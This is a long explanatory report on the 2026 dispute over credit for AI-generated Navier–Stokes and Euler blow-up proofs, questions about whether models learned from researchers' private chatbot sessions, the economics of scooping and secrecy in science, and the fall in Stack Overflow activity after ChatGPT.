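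Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa pioneered the use of an external force to make solutions blow up. Most of their colleagues were simulating promising flows on computers and then accounting for every possible error, but Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 dissertation did not use computers. The two men add together infinitely many layers, each a solution of the equations that does not blow up on its own, so that the total does. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the total force can be rough, and a blow-up with a rough force does not count for the prize. By 2023 they had proved a blow-up of this kind for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity. The missing step was to keep the total force smooth, and anyone who read their papers could try it.

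### From the rumour to the proof

Buckmaster and Alpöge took up the method about a year before the dispute, using several AI models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when they obtained a blow-up with smooth forcing for the Euler equations. By 22 August they had checked the proof in Lean. Buckmaster found the machine-written argument horrendous to read, so they held the result back while they tried to turn it into a readable paper.

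Meanwhile a rumour spread that Anthropic had solved a major open problem. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its researchers heard on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved. They had been training a new internal model since 28 August, with unusually good results, and decided to try it on every open Millennium problem and a few others. They gave some groups of agents versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem and gave other groups C and D.

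The researchers also gave agents easier problems. Nearly 100 agents worked on the Euler equations for about 50 hours and found a blow-up that needed no outside force. In that respect, the result was stronger than Buckmaster and Alpöge's. OpenAI then moved agents off the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass the most useful ideas from each group to the others. The group that succeeded had around 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and the Lean version took another 17 hours.

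On 3 September, when those agents were already running, Buckmaster had written to a mathematician at OpenAI that he and Alpöge were collaborating privately and that Anthropic was not running the project. By his account, the reply included an invitation to share details so that OpenAI could avoid competing with him, and an offer of free computing. He put off talking until the following week, but OpenAI pressed for an earlier conversation, and they spoke on Sunday 6 September.

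Just before midnight on 7 September, Buckmaster released three results together with a statement about the calls. He apologised for the quality of the papers and wrote that one "can only be described as AI slop". OpenAI published its proof about twelve hours later. Whoever is right about the calls, the race harmed other mathematicians, who received a major result in a form that its own authors thought unfit to publish.

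### Two accounts of 6 September

Buckmaster spoke privately with Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, twice that afternoon. Alpöge did not take part. Bubeck gave his own account of the conversations on 8 September. *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, an article by the technology news site TNW, compares the two accounts, but TNW could not verify either.

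| Point in dispute | Buckmaster | Bubeck and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI offered | The pair would post their Euler result a day before OpenAI posted its proof, or Buckmaster alone would write up OpenAI's proof and credit its model | A coordinated release that recognised the pair's priority, with sight of the prompts and later the proof, and perhaps lead authorship of a rewrite for Buckmaster |
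| Alpöge's authorship | Bubeck twice said that he wanted Alpöge removed | Bubeck never asked to remove Alpöge from his own work, but thought it wrong for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's |
| Human part in the proof | Bubeck's team claimed very little, but a whole team turned out to have worked on it | The team lacked research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not add to the mathematics |
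| Whose project the Euler work was | A personal collaboration without any agreement with either employer | At least partly Anthropic's, since the pair said they had used its internal models |
| "Why would you ruin your career?" | A threat, made when he said he would go public | A very poor choice of words, in reply to a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press |

Bubeck apologised for the career remark and says that he took it back on the spot.

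Bubeck's and Buckmaster's accounts of the dispute over Alpöge's authorship may conflict less than they seem to. Bubeck admits saying that things would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic. If he was talking about a paper on OpenAI's proof, he could have wanted Alpöge left off that paper but not off the Euler result, and Buckmaster could still have reported his words accurately. Bubeck also wanted to let the pair use OpenAI's internal model to get from Euler to Navier–Stokes themselves, but did not know how to give a competitor's employee access to it.

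The offer of joint credit also rested on a mistake. When Bubeck wrote in his first text message to Alpöge that all the academic honours for the historic result would go to the pair, he believed that they had solved Navier–Stokes too. He learned on the call that they had solved only the Euler case, which meant that OpenAI had solved Navier–Stokes first.

OpenAI's own description of the work supports Buckmaster's view of the human role in it. The company's staff chose the problems, moved agents between them, pooled the groups' ideas and switched to a better version of the model partway through. They did much more than type in a question, though this is compatible with Bubeck's claim that nobody on the team could help with fluid dynamics.

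Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed Bubeck within half an hour and said that everyone had acted with integrity. He had spent much of the weekend talking to the team, so his support probably reflects what its members told him. He is a better witness to why the project began, and he agreed with Buckmaster that OpenAI had started it because of the rumours.

### Whether the model learned from the drafts

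Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project. On the calls he asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. He says he was told that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no reply.

Two days later OpenAI replied in writing that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the mathematicians' work before the pair released it, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" of its products had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. De-identified data are records with names and other personal details removed.

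The two parts of that answer concern different ways a conversation could reach a model. A company can check its logs to see whether an agent opened a stored conversation. Training on a conversation makes small changes to the model's internal numbers, and afterwards it is very hard to tell which text gave the model an idea. OpenAI could therefore firmly deny the lookup while hedging about the training. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay signed "a worried Belgian researcher", points out that a conversation without its author's name can still contain an original strategy or a sequence of lemmas. The essayist knows Buckmaster a little and sympathises with him, but rejects talk of plagiarism or theft without further evidence.

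The evidence is limited and points both ways. The new model began training on 28 August, thirteen days after the pair's breakthrough, so the dates do not rule out influence. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's method for Navier–Stokes resembled the pair's, while its method for the Euler equations was different. The resemblance could be innocent, because both teams built on published work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the web.

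Buckmaster took the word "forced" on the call as a warning sign. He wrote that hardly anyone else was working on that route and that nobody would reach it in a few days by giving a model the problem statement. However, versions C and D of the official statement include forcing, and OpenAI says it tried all four versions. His suspicion would be stronger if the company had sent its agents only to the forced versions. He also wrote that he had not seen OpenAI's proof, did not know how the model had found it or whether it had used the pair's data, and was accusing nobody.

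According to TNW, it would help to settle the matter to know which products and plans the pair used, whether the data from them was eligible for training, and what the agents' logs contain. Peter Woit of Columbia University went further in *A Modest Proposal*, urging mathematicians to demand that OpenAI document the agents, training data, prompts and dates, partly to settle priority and partly so that others could use the method. He also thought that a result obtained by simply telling an AI to solve a problem could be treated differently from one that took original human work, and a record of the prompts would let journals tell them apart.

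### Andreas Thom's complaint

Andreas Thom, a group theorist at TU Dresden, had asked OpenAI about his own ChatGPT conversations a month earlier. On 1 August the company announced that a version of its Astra model had solved ten long-standing problems. One solution was the first example of a group (roughly, a system of symmetries) that is not "sofic", meaning that shufflings of finite sets cannot approximate it as closely as one likes. Thom and a Dresden colleague had spent months discussing related work with ChatGPT.

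According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026), Thom emailed Bubeck and his colleague Mark Sellke to ask whether those conversations had entered the training data and whether the system could access them while working on the proof. Sellke replied in one line that this had not happened. After OpenAI published its caveat about Navier–Stokes, Thom called the answer unjustifiably broad and, in hindsight, dishonest, because he thought it covered only direct access.

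Thom has good reason to question the denial. If OpenAI could not rule out in September that de-identified usage data had helped the model, it is hard to see how its one-line denial could rule it out in August. Thom had turned off training on his account on 29 June, but that did not cover his earlier conversations.

Thom's evidence about the proof itself is weaker. He was surprised that Astra took the route he had developed with the mathematician Gábor Kun, since most specialists preferred methods based on quantum games. But he and Kun had published that route, so a model could have learned it from their papers. According to The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?*, OpenAI traced the key step to their programme. Thom does not claim to have proof and has asked OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial. OpenAI had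 not responded publicly by 10 September.

Torres (2026), in *No. 025* of a newsletter about AI and science, suggests that the two complaints form a pattern. The complaints show that two groups of mathematicians could not find out what had happened to their conversations. But they are poor evidence that private sessions produced the proofs, because in both cases the method was already in print.

### Prize, credit and data since September

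OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the Millennium Prize, and Altman says the company offered to suggest Buckmaster and Alpöge for it instead. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved after the announcement because, as Torres notes, official recognition requires a two-year review. A decision is therefore unlikely before autumn 2028.

OpenAI recognises the pair's priority for the forced Euler equations and claims Navier–Stokes for itself. Neither claim does much to credit the people who began the programme. In its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), the European Mathematical Society called the proof a milestone but stressed that its strategy is closely related to one from Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose papers OpenAI cites. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa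 the heroes of the story. Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal.

OpenAI's paper names only the company as its author. The Belgian essayist objects that readers cannot tell who supplied the strategy or what the staff and the agents each did. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but not where the ideas came from. The European Mathematical Society left authorship and credit as questions for mathematicians to resolve. It also worried that OpenAI's model was not available to other researchers.

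Data use became an issue again on 30 October, when OpenAI emailed users of its product Daybreak Blue to say that from 29 November it would train models on sessions from personal accounts, with no separate way to opt out. Within hours it promised one. AI Founders' *OpenAI's Daybreak Blue U-Turn Shows the Toggle Was Never Your Contract* (2026) concluded that users get their protection from the tier they pay for and should not rely on a switch in the settings. We can't infer anything about the drafts in Codex from this episode, but it shows that the terms a researcher checks at the start of a project may change before it ends.

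### What the proof cost

OpenAI executives told reporters that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several million dollars when speaking to Quanta Magazine. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* reports that company representatives said at a news conference that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort.

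These figures seem to measure different things. Companies charge for AI by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. OpenAI's agents produced about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems they tried. The software developer Simon Willison also priced that output at $15 million, or $50 per million tokens, using the rates for Astra. Navier–Stokes alone took about 130 billion tokens, or $6.5 million at the same rate, which agrees with Bubeck's figure.

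OpenAI said that it had spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten August results, so Navier–Stokes cost more than 3,000 times as much. Neither figure covers the full cost of a discovery. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, remarked that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. The Navier–Stokes figure excludes salaries and the cost of training the model, but it is still more than six times the prize, so the prize money would not have justified the spending. OpenAI was paying for a demonstration of its model, and few university departments could have afforded the same attempt.

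### Proofs that nobody has announced

A company can also finish a proof and keep quiet about it, at least for a while. The clearest public evidence of this comes from the 6 October release that Calegari criticised, which included 372 results that OpenAI published together on the recommendation of an advisory group of mathematicians. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes one of them, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The file is dated 23 September, thirteen days before the release.

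Thirteen days is not a long delay. Buckmaster and Alpöge kept their Lean-checked Euler proof private for about sixteen days, for the respectable reason that they wanted to write it up properly, and OpenAI may have been checking its results or waiting for advice. But people working on the same problem had no way of knowing. Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had been trying to prove the conjecture for as long as he had known her.

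Something similar may have happened on 23 November. Anthropic released a proof that two classes of algebraic computation, VP and VNP, are different, a problem theorists had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for the more famous P versus NP question. OpenAI released its own proof later that day. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that the two proofs establish different bounds and that Anthropic's is stronger, so OpenAI had not simply repeated its competitor's theorem. Either OpenAI had held an unpublished solution to a major problem until a competitor's release forced it to publish, or it produced a proof within hours, which would mean that a public announcement can now prompt a second proof the same day.

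### What OpenAI drew on

OpenAI used a public line of research. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method, and Buckmaster and Alpöge built on it as well. This did not deplete the papers, but Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa lost the chance to take the last step. Martínez-Zoroa said that it would have been nice to do it themselves, but that he was very happy for Buckmaster. Any mathematician who publishes an unfinished programme accepts that risk, in return for credit from whoever completes it. Specialists have credited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, but the BBC and *Le Soir* headlines that the Belgian essayist quotes mention only OpenAI.

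The rumour is equally well established, since both OpenAI and Altman say that it prompted the attempt. It was partly wrong, because the pair had not solved a Millennium problem, but it was still valuable. Suppose that a proof is worth $50 million to a company in publicity and that an attempt costs $6.5 million. If the company sees a 5% chance of success, the attempt is worth $2.5 million on average, which is less than it costs. If a rumour that someone else has succeeded raises the chance to 20%, the attempt is worth $10 million and the company goes ahead. The rumour can have this effect without containing any mathematics, as long as it suggests that the problem is within reach.

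Buckmaster and Alpöge had not shared their progress, so the rumour about it was not a commons. Their lead over other teams was private and rival, but they could not reliably protect it once people began to talk. The essayist sees a question of fairness even if nobody broke a confidence, because a company that hears of a small team's progress can put thousands of agents on the same problem within days. No rule forbids this, and mathematicians have always raced one another after hearing gossip, though seldom with such unequal resources.

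Little is established about the private sessions. Buckmaster says the drafts went into Codex, and OpenAI says it cannot exclude an indirect effect on its models. If the model did learn from them, the case would be closer to a supplier passing on a client's plans than to overgrazing, since a paying customer's working notes were never open to all. Contract terms and audits would then be more useful than rules for a commons. Only OpenAI holds the records that could show whether the model learned from the drafts.

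## Why researchers stop sharing unfinished work

OpenAI put its agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing gossip about an unfinished project. On the day the company announced its proof, Tao wrote that "the rumor of someone working on a problem" can now set off "a massive amount of AI-powered effort to flatten it" before the original project reaches its full potential. He feared that researchers would stop telling one another about promising directions, reversing centuries of open science and doing lasting damage to mathematics.

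Economists have long studied when scientists benefit from secrecy, and they have measured what scientists lose when someone else publishes the same result first. There is much less evidence on whether AI has made anyone more secretive.

### Credit for being first

A company can sell a better pump it invents, but a mathematician cannot charge for the use of a theorem, which matters more the more people use it. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that a scientist's property rights are "whittled down to just this one", other people's recognition that the scientist brought the result into being. The economists Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, connect this with a 1994 argument by Partha Dasgupta and Paul David that credit provides much of the incentive in basic research that profit provides in industry.

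Public goods tend to be undersupplied, and priority, the credit for being first, partly solves this problem for research. Scientists have to publish a result to claim it, so their wish for credit brings results into print, where anyone can use them. But they get no priority for an unfinished result. Until the paper is published, any detail they share may help a competitor finish first, which scientists call scooping. Scientists often do have competitors working on the same problem. Merton collected 264 cases of several people making the same discovery, according to Carolyn Stein's lecture slides on priority.

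Dasgupta and David saw that competition for credit could therefore encourage secrecy. Their example was structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, where researchers deliberately delayed releasing their experimental data, according to Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025). Historians of the field say it is secretive because projects are expensive and competitors can easily copy the work once someone has paid for it. In Hill and Stein's survey of structural biologists, 80% said that they rarely or never circulate a finding before a journal publishes it. A promising direction in mathematics may be even easier to copy, since it can take months to find but only a sentence to describe.

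Announcing a result too early can also stop other people from working on it. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) says he added what he considers his best theorem to the last slide of a conference talk as an informal remark. He had already left academia to found a machine-learning company and never wrote out a proof, but he hoped some young mathematician would. He now thinks that by claiming the result he "had killed the incentive for anyone to write it up", because much of the credit for that person's work would have gone to him.

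Researchers still discuss unfinished work because it helps them. Van Doorn's exchange with Tao on the Erdős problems website left him with an argument that had held up to criticism from a leading mathematician.

### When sharing an idea pays

An illustration with invented numbers shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose that a researcher who works alone on an idea has a 0.4 chance of solving the problem, and that full credit for the solution is worth 1. Talking about the idea brings in corrections and suggestions, which raise the chance to 0.6 unless somebody who hears of it gets there first. That happens with probability *q*, and a scooped researcher keeps a share *s* of the credit. Sharing is then worth

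(1 − *q*) × 0.6 + *q* × *s*

and keeping quiet is worth 0.4.

If a scooped researcher gets nothing (*s* = 0), sharing is better than staying silent only while *q* is below 1/3. At *q* = 0.5, sharing is worth 0.30, less than the 0.4 from staying silent. If colleagues give the scooped researcher half the credit, sharing at the same risk is worth 0.55. When *s* is above 0.4, sharing is better however likely a scoop is, because even a researcher who is certain to be scooped gets more than they would by staying silent.

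AI affects the sum mainly through *q*. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Dave Anderson (2026) of Ohio State University describes testing how exposed a published problem now is. He pointed Anthropic's Claude to a public list of open problems in algebraic combinatorics, asked which three looked most ready to be solved, and set Claude and ChatGPT to work on them. His messages contained no mathematics and mostly told the models to keep going. They struggled with one problem and produced solutions to the other two in a couple of hours each. Anderson had neither checked the solutions carefully nor run them through the proof checker Lean, but he thought the papers good enough to send to referees. He calls a list of open problems "a bullseye painted on your field". Mathematicians compile such lists partly to give doctoral students something to work on, and a student who picks a problem from one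 now competes with anyone who has an AI subscription and a few free hours.

The researcher's choice also affects everyone else in the field. Suppose ten researchers all face *q* = 0.5 and *s* = 0, and each idea one of them shares adds 0.03 to every other researcher's chance.

| One researcher's choice | The other nine share | The other nine hide |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Hide | 0.67 | 0.40 |

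Each researcher gets 0.10 more by hiding an idea than by sharing it, whatever the others do, so all ten hide and get 0.40 each. If all ten shared, each would get 0.57. A researcher who shares loses 0.10 but gives the other nine a total of 0.27. Hardin's herders face the same conflict, but here the loss comes from people contributing too little. Group size matters too, because with four researchers or fewer, sharing an idea would give the others at most 0.09 in total, less than the 0.10 the sharer loses.

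These figures leave out the public, which gains from a solution whoever finds it. If every scoop is a correct solution, an idea shared at *q* = 0.5 leads to an answer with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.8, while a hidden idea leads to one with probability 0.4. A researcher who keeps quiet to protect a tenth of a unit of credit therefore halves the chance that anybody gets the answer. By this measure, a company that acts on a rumour helps people if the answer is what they want. Tao objects that a project yields more than its answer, which this illustration does not count.

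It also assumes that nobody else will find a hidden idea. If someone else reaches the same result independently with probability *r*, hiding is worth 0.4 × (1 − *r*), and at *q* = 0.5 sharing becomes the better choice once *r* is above 0.25. Researchers therefore gain less by withholding hints as AI systems become able to discover more without them.

### Talking to a few people

Researchers also have a choice between telling everybody and telling nobody. In an economic model of conversation between competitors, two players take turns offering ideas, and a player can think of the next idea only after hearing the last one truthfully. Someone who holds an idea back gets one step ahead but ends the exchange, since the other player now has nothing to build on. Honest conversation can last if

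*p* × *β* ≥ *θ*

where *p* is the chance that the listener comes back with a further idea, *β* is the value of each new idea as a fraction of the one before, and *θ* is the share of the market for which the two compete. With *p* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.9, for example, the players go on talking as long as they compete for no more than 54% of it. If listeners came up with ideas just as often without hearing the previous one, honest talk would break down at any level of competition.

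The model also implies that rough ideas can spread widely among acquaintances, while well-developed and valuable ones stay within small groups. An AI company that hears of an idea second-hand sends nothing back, so *p* is zero and the researcher has no reason to let the idea reach it. This suggests that researchers would choose their listeners more carefully before they stopped sharing ideas altogether. However, ideas can also leak from small groups, as Buckmaster and Alpöge discovered.

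### What losing a race costs

The best measurements of how often scoops happen, and how much credit the loser keeps, come from structural biology. Journals require biologists to deposit a structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public repository, before publishing it. The data usually stay hidden for two to six months, until the paper comes out, so two teams that deposit the same structure during that time can't have copied each other's deposits. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of the 67,297 projects in their data, and compared the winners with the losers. Little-known and famous teams each beat the other fairly often, so Hill and Stein treat the outcome as close to unpredictable.

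Losing a race to publish did less harm than one might expect. Scooped papers were nearly 20% less likely than the winning papers to appear in a top-ten journal and received 21% fewer citations, or 44% of each pair's combined total. Most of the citation gap came from where the papers were published, since scooped papers trailed by only 4% when Hill and Stein compared papers within the same journal. They then asked 822 structural biologists what they would expect to happen to a scooped paper.

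| After submitting a paper | What biologists expected | What the data show |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a scoop before publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of publishing despite a scoop | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost, compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

In an interview with Kellogg Insight (2025), Hill said of these scientists: "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not." In the illustration, sharing is worthwhile at any level of risk if *s* is 0.44. But the biologists guessed a 59% loss, which would leave the scooped paper with about 29% of the combined citations, and at *s* = 0.29 sharing is worthwhile only while *q* is below about 0.65. Some researchers may therefore withhold ideas because of an exaggerated fear of being scooped, which better information would reduce.

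Mathematicians worried about AI, however, have reasons to expect worse than 44%. Both teams in these races had finished their work, whereas a mathematician whose idea gets out may have nothing to publish. Biologists who lost a race after collecting data but before depositing a structure took 1.4 years longer to deposit than those who lost later, though they used the time to add structures and analysis and build on the winner's findings. Hill and Stein point out that a second experiment has some value as a check on the first, so a scooped paper may get more attention in biology than in pure mathematics. A second proof is useful if it uses different ideas, but few people need one to believe a theorem that Lean has already verified.

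Reputation also affects who gets the credit. Well-known laboratories took 65% of the combined citations when they scooped obscure ones, while obscure laboratories took only 46% when they scooped well-known ones. A mathematician who loses to an AI company with a press office is in the same position as an obscure laboratory. Scientists who had lost a race also received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and the drop was larger for novices (34%) than for veterans (16%).

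### Secrecy before chatbots

Scientists withheld data and materials from one another long before AI could have been a reason. In 2002 Eric Campbell of Massachusetts General Hospital and his colleagues published a survey of geneticists and other life scientists at the 100 American universities with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health. Of the 3,000 people they contacted, 1,849 replied, according to HealthDay's *Selfish Science*. Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002) reports that 47% of the geneticists who had asked a colleague for data or materials behind a published paper had been refused at least once in the previous three years. According to the medical blog KevinMD (2011), the usual reasons were the effort involved and the wish to protect publications that the scientists or their students still hoped to write, while few worried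 about commercial value.

*Data withholding and the next generation of scientists* describes a 2003 survey of 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, 23% of whom had been refused information, data, materials or programs.

Because people may misremember refusals, direct checks are useful. *Mine, Yours, Ours?*, an audit of published studies of human genetic variation, found that 23.2% of datasets were missing from the papers and public databases, and that authors still withheld 16.6% of datasets after repeated emails. *Data sharing statements* reports replies from 137 of 419 clinical scientists contacted about data their papers had promised on request. Only 43, about one in ten of those contacted, were able or willing to share.

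All of these figures concern work already in print, for which the author had the credit and less to fear. Researchers seem to have been more willing to share work in progress than these refusals suggest. Physics World reported on an earlier survey in which most researchers said they disclosed results before publication, which surprised a commentator who had thought biologists were more guarded. However, disclosing a result at a conference is different from describing an idea that has not yet worked. The report also mentions a suggestion to repeat the survey after about five years, and repeating it now would be a fair test of Tao's prediction.

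### What scientists say they have changed

Nobody appears to have tested whether researchers are withholding work because of AI. No survey or count of posted papers from 2025 or 2026 shows that they are, and the claim rests on testimony and reasoning.

Researchers' testimony is mostly about AI tools. Zhang Jiaxin reported in China's *Science and Technology Daily* in October 2026 that Sandra Laurentino, who studies reproductive epigenetics at the University of Münster, now uses AI only to look for errors in code. She first replaces the names of variables and parameters with generic labels so that they reveal nothing about her experiments. Samuel Mehr, who studies hearing and the mind at the University of Auckland, forbids his students to upload protected information to commercial models and advises them against using the models at any stage of research.

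These precautions limit the help the scientists get from chatbots, but they take little from other researchers. Laurentino can hide her variable names from a chatbot and still describe the experiment to colleagues at a conference. Tao worries about people who stop describing their work to colleagues, and the examples so far don't show this happening. Even Noga Alon, who has given up on Erdős problems, has not said that he is hiding anything.

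The caution about chatbots has spread beyond mathematics. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new family of enzyme systems by searching large amounts of DNA. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a doctoral student at the University of Copenhagen, replied that he and his colleagues had been studying related enzymes since 2022 and had shared unpublished material with Claude over several years. He saw clear overlaps but had no evidence that Anthropic had used his work. Anthropic said it had not known of any research describing the same discovery and had not trained Claude on users' conversations. It said Claude's contribution was to recognise the enzymes as part of a larger system.

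Scientists in this position can't check such an answer themselves. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), a summary of a *Science* article, notes that conversations with chatbots may contain questions that a group has spent years developing. It adds that OpenAI has investigated Buckmaster and Alpöge's recent Codex sessions and ruled them out as a source, which is a firmer denial than the company gave in September.

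Avoiding chatbots may not protect a researcher. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, told reporters that AI agents could keep making discoveries from what humanity has already published, even without seeing anyone's private data. In the illustration's terms, he expects *r* to rise. If he is right, more scientists will lose races to AI whether or not they keep their plans private, and many will wrongly suspect a leak.

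### Publishing sooner

The threat of being scooped can make researchers withhold unfinished work, but it can also make them publish finished results earlier, because publication is the only way to protect a result. Buckmaster's hurried release in September was an example.

AI shortens the wait by speeding up the work between an idea and a paper. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use, and 98% of those who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it completes research tasks faster. The scientists also still shared their ideas with ChatGPT, typically asking it to refine or assess an idea of their own when they worked on a specific research question. However,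 the sample includes only people who had signed up for the plan, so it leaves out anyone who had stopped using ChatGPT out of distrust. All three researchers work for OpenAI or under contract to it.

Suppose competitors have a 5% chance each month of scooping a shared idea. If the paper takes a year, the total risk is 46%, and a researcher who would get no credit after being scooped does better to hide the idea. If AI cuts the time to four months, the risk drops to 19% and sharing becomes the better choice. But competitors have the same tools. If their monthly chance doubles to 10%, the risk over four months is 34%, just high enough that hiding the idea is better again.

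Rushing can also lower the quality of research. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein used what biologists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would attract. Teams finished structures near the top of this ranking more than two months faster than those near the bottom, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. Promising proteins might simply be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein also looked at government-funded groups whose job was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and who cared less about being first. The pattern was weaker there, which suggests that competition is a cause. Later teams made up most of the lost quality, but the repeated experiments have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971.

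A researcher who wants to post every partial result to claim priority will also run into limits. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the free archive where most mathematicians post their papers, capped each person at two new submissions a month. Hahnel (2026), in *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?*, reports that arXiv called the cap a stopgap while it adapts its checks to the volume of submissions. Few mathematicians write more than two papers a month, but someone racing an AI system might want to post short notes more often.

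Institutions could instead make being scooped less damaging. *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (Harlev, 2026), a doctoral student's open letter, urges committees to name the activities they expect to stay valuable as AI improves and give them weight in this year's hiring. A young mathematician hoping for a job awarded on those terms would lose less by being scooped. Some journals already offer a grace period during which they will consider a scooped paper, much as some gene-sequence databases let data contributors publish first. A grace period protects a researcher who has nearly finished a paper, but not one who has only described an idea to a colleague.

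## Stack Overflow and the fall in public questions and answers

Posts on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, are public and dated, so anyone can count them, unlike the ideas that researchers keep to themselves. People asked 207,169 questions there in March 2014, the site's busiest month, and 969 in September 2026.

Stack Overflow opened in 2008. A programmer describes a problem, often with the code that fails, and other programmers suggest solutions. Readers vote on the answers, and the person who asked can mark one as accepted. *A boarded-up high street*, a newsletter article from the free-market think tank IEA, puts the archive at 83 million questions and answers.

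People who answer questions on Stack Overflow are unpaid. Votes add to their public reputation score, and active members earn badges. *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* (Gans, 2024) cites research that attributes a significant part of their motivation to showing off their skill, which can help their careers. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) adds that answering questions sharpens the answerer's skills.

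Contributors release their posts under a Creative Commons licence, which they cannot later withdraw. Anyone may copy, adapt and sell the text if they credit the author and share adaptations on the same terms. Like any public good, the archive cannot be used up, so AI companies could harm it only by reducing what people add.

### Private answers

A programmer who asks a chatbot gets an answer in seconds, without the risk of having the question closed as a duplicate. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* ("Stack Overflow under 1,000 questions a month"), calls this progress for the individual. But the chatbot's answer stays in one person's chat history, whereas someone who had the same problem two years later used to find the old question on Stack Overflow, with its answers, objections, and perhaps a warning that the solution no longer worked in version 3.

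Public questions and answers can decline without anyone resenting AI companies, because people who asked questions on Stack Overflow mostly wanted help, and the public record was a by-product. That record also helped to train the chatbots. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the last major models whose developers disclosed their training data, such as the first LLaMA, drew explicitly on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow.

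### Measuring the effect of ChatGPT

The number of posts was already falling before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so comparing the numbers before and after would overstate AI's effect. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites where they expected ChatGPT to matter less. Two were for programmers in Russia and China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. The other two were for university-level and research mathematics, which early ChatGPT did poorly. The researchers subtracted the change at the four sites from the change at Stack Overflow, which removes anything that affected all five, such as holidays.

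Over the first six months, Stack Overflow had 15% fewer posts than the comparison implied. The gap widened as more people took up ChatGPT, and levelled off at about 25% by the end of April 2023. In absolute terms, weekly posts had drifted down from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, and then fell to 40,000 in half a year. That is almost three years of the earlier decline in six months. (The paper says more than five years, which does not match its own figures.)

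The 25% estimate is probably too low. Some Russian and Chinese programmers still got access to ChatGPT, and any answers people pasted from it into Stack Overflow would hide part of the fall, although the site banned such answers within a week. The estimate for questions alone was smaller, about 10%, and statistically weaker. Researchers can't simply extend the comparison to later years, because chatbots have since become good at mathematics and available in Russia and China.

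*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) used a different method and found a similar fall of roughly 20% within 15 weeks. The two studies differ on who left. Burtch and his colleagues found a sharp drop among new users, whereas del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts by first-timers fell by only 8%, compared with about 22% for people with 1 to 100 earlier posts and 15% for those with more.

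### The decline before ChatGPT

Monthly counts of questions, which Cornelißen took from the network's public database, cover the years since then.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The database leaves out deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete old ones, so the true fall is probably steeper than the recorded one. Counts for a given month shrink over time. The count for July 2026 was 1,442 when a trade site first reported it and had fallen to 1,175 by late October.

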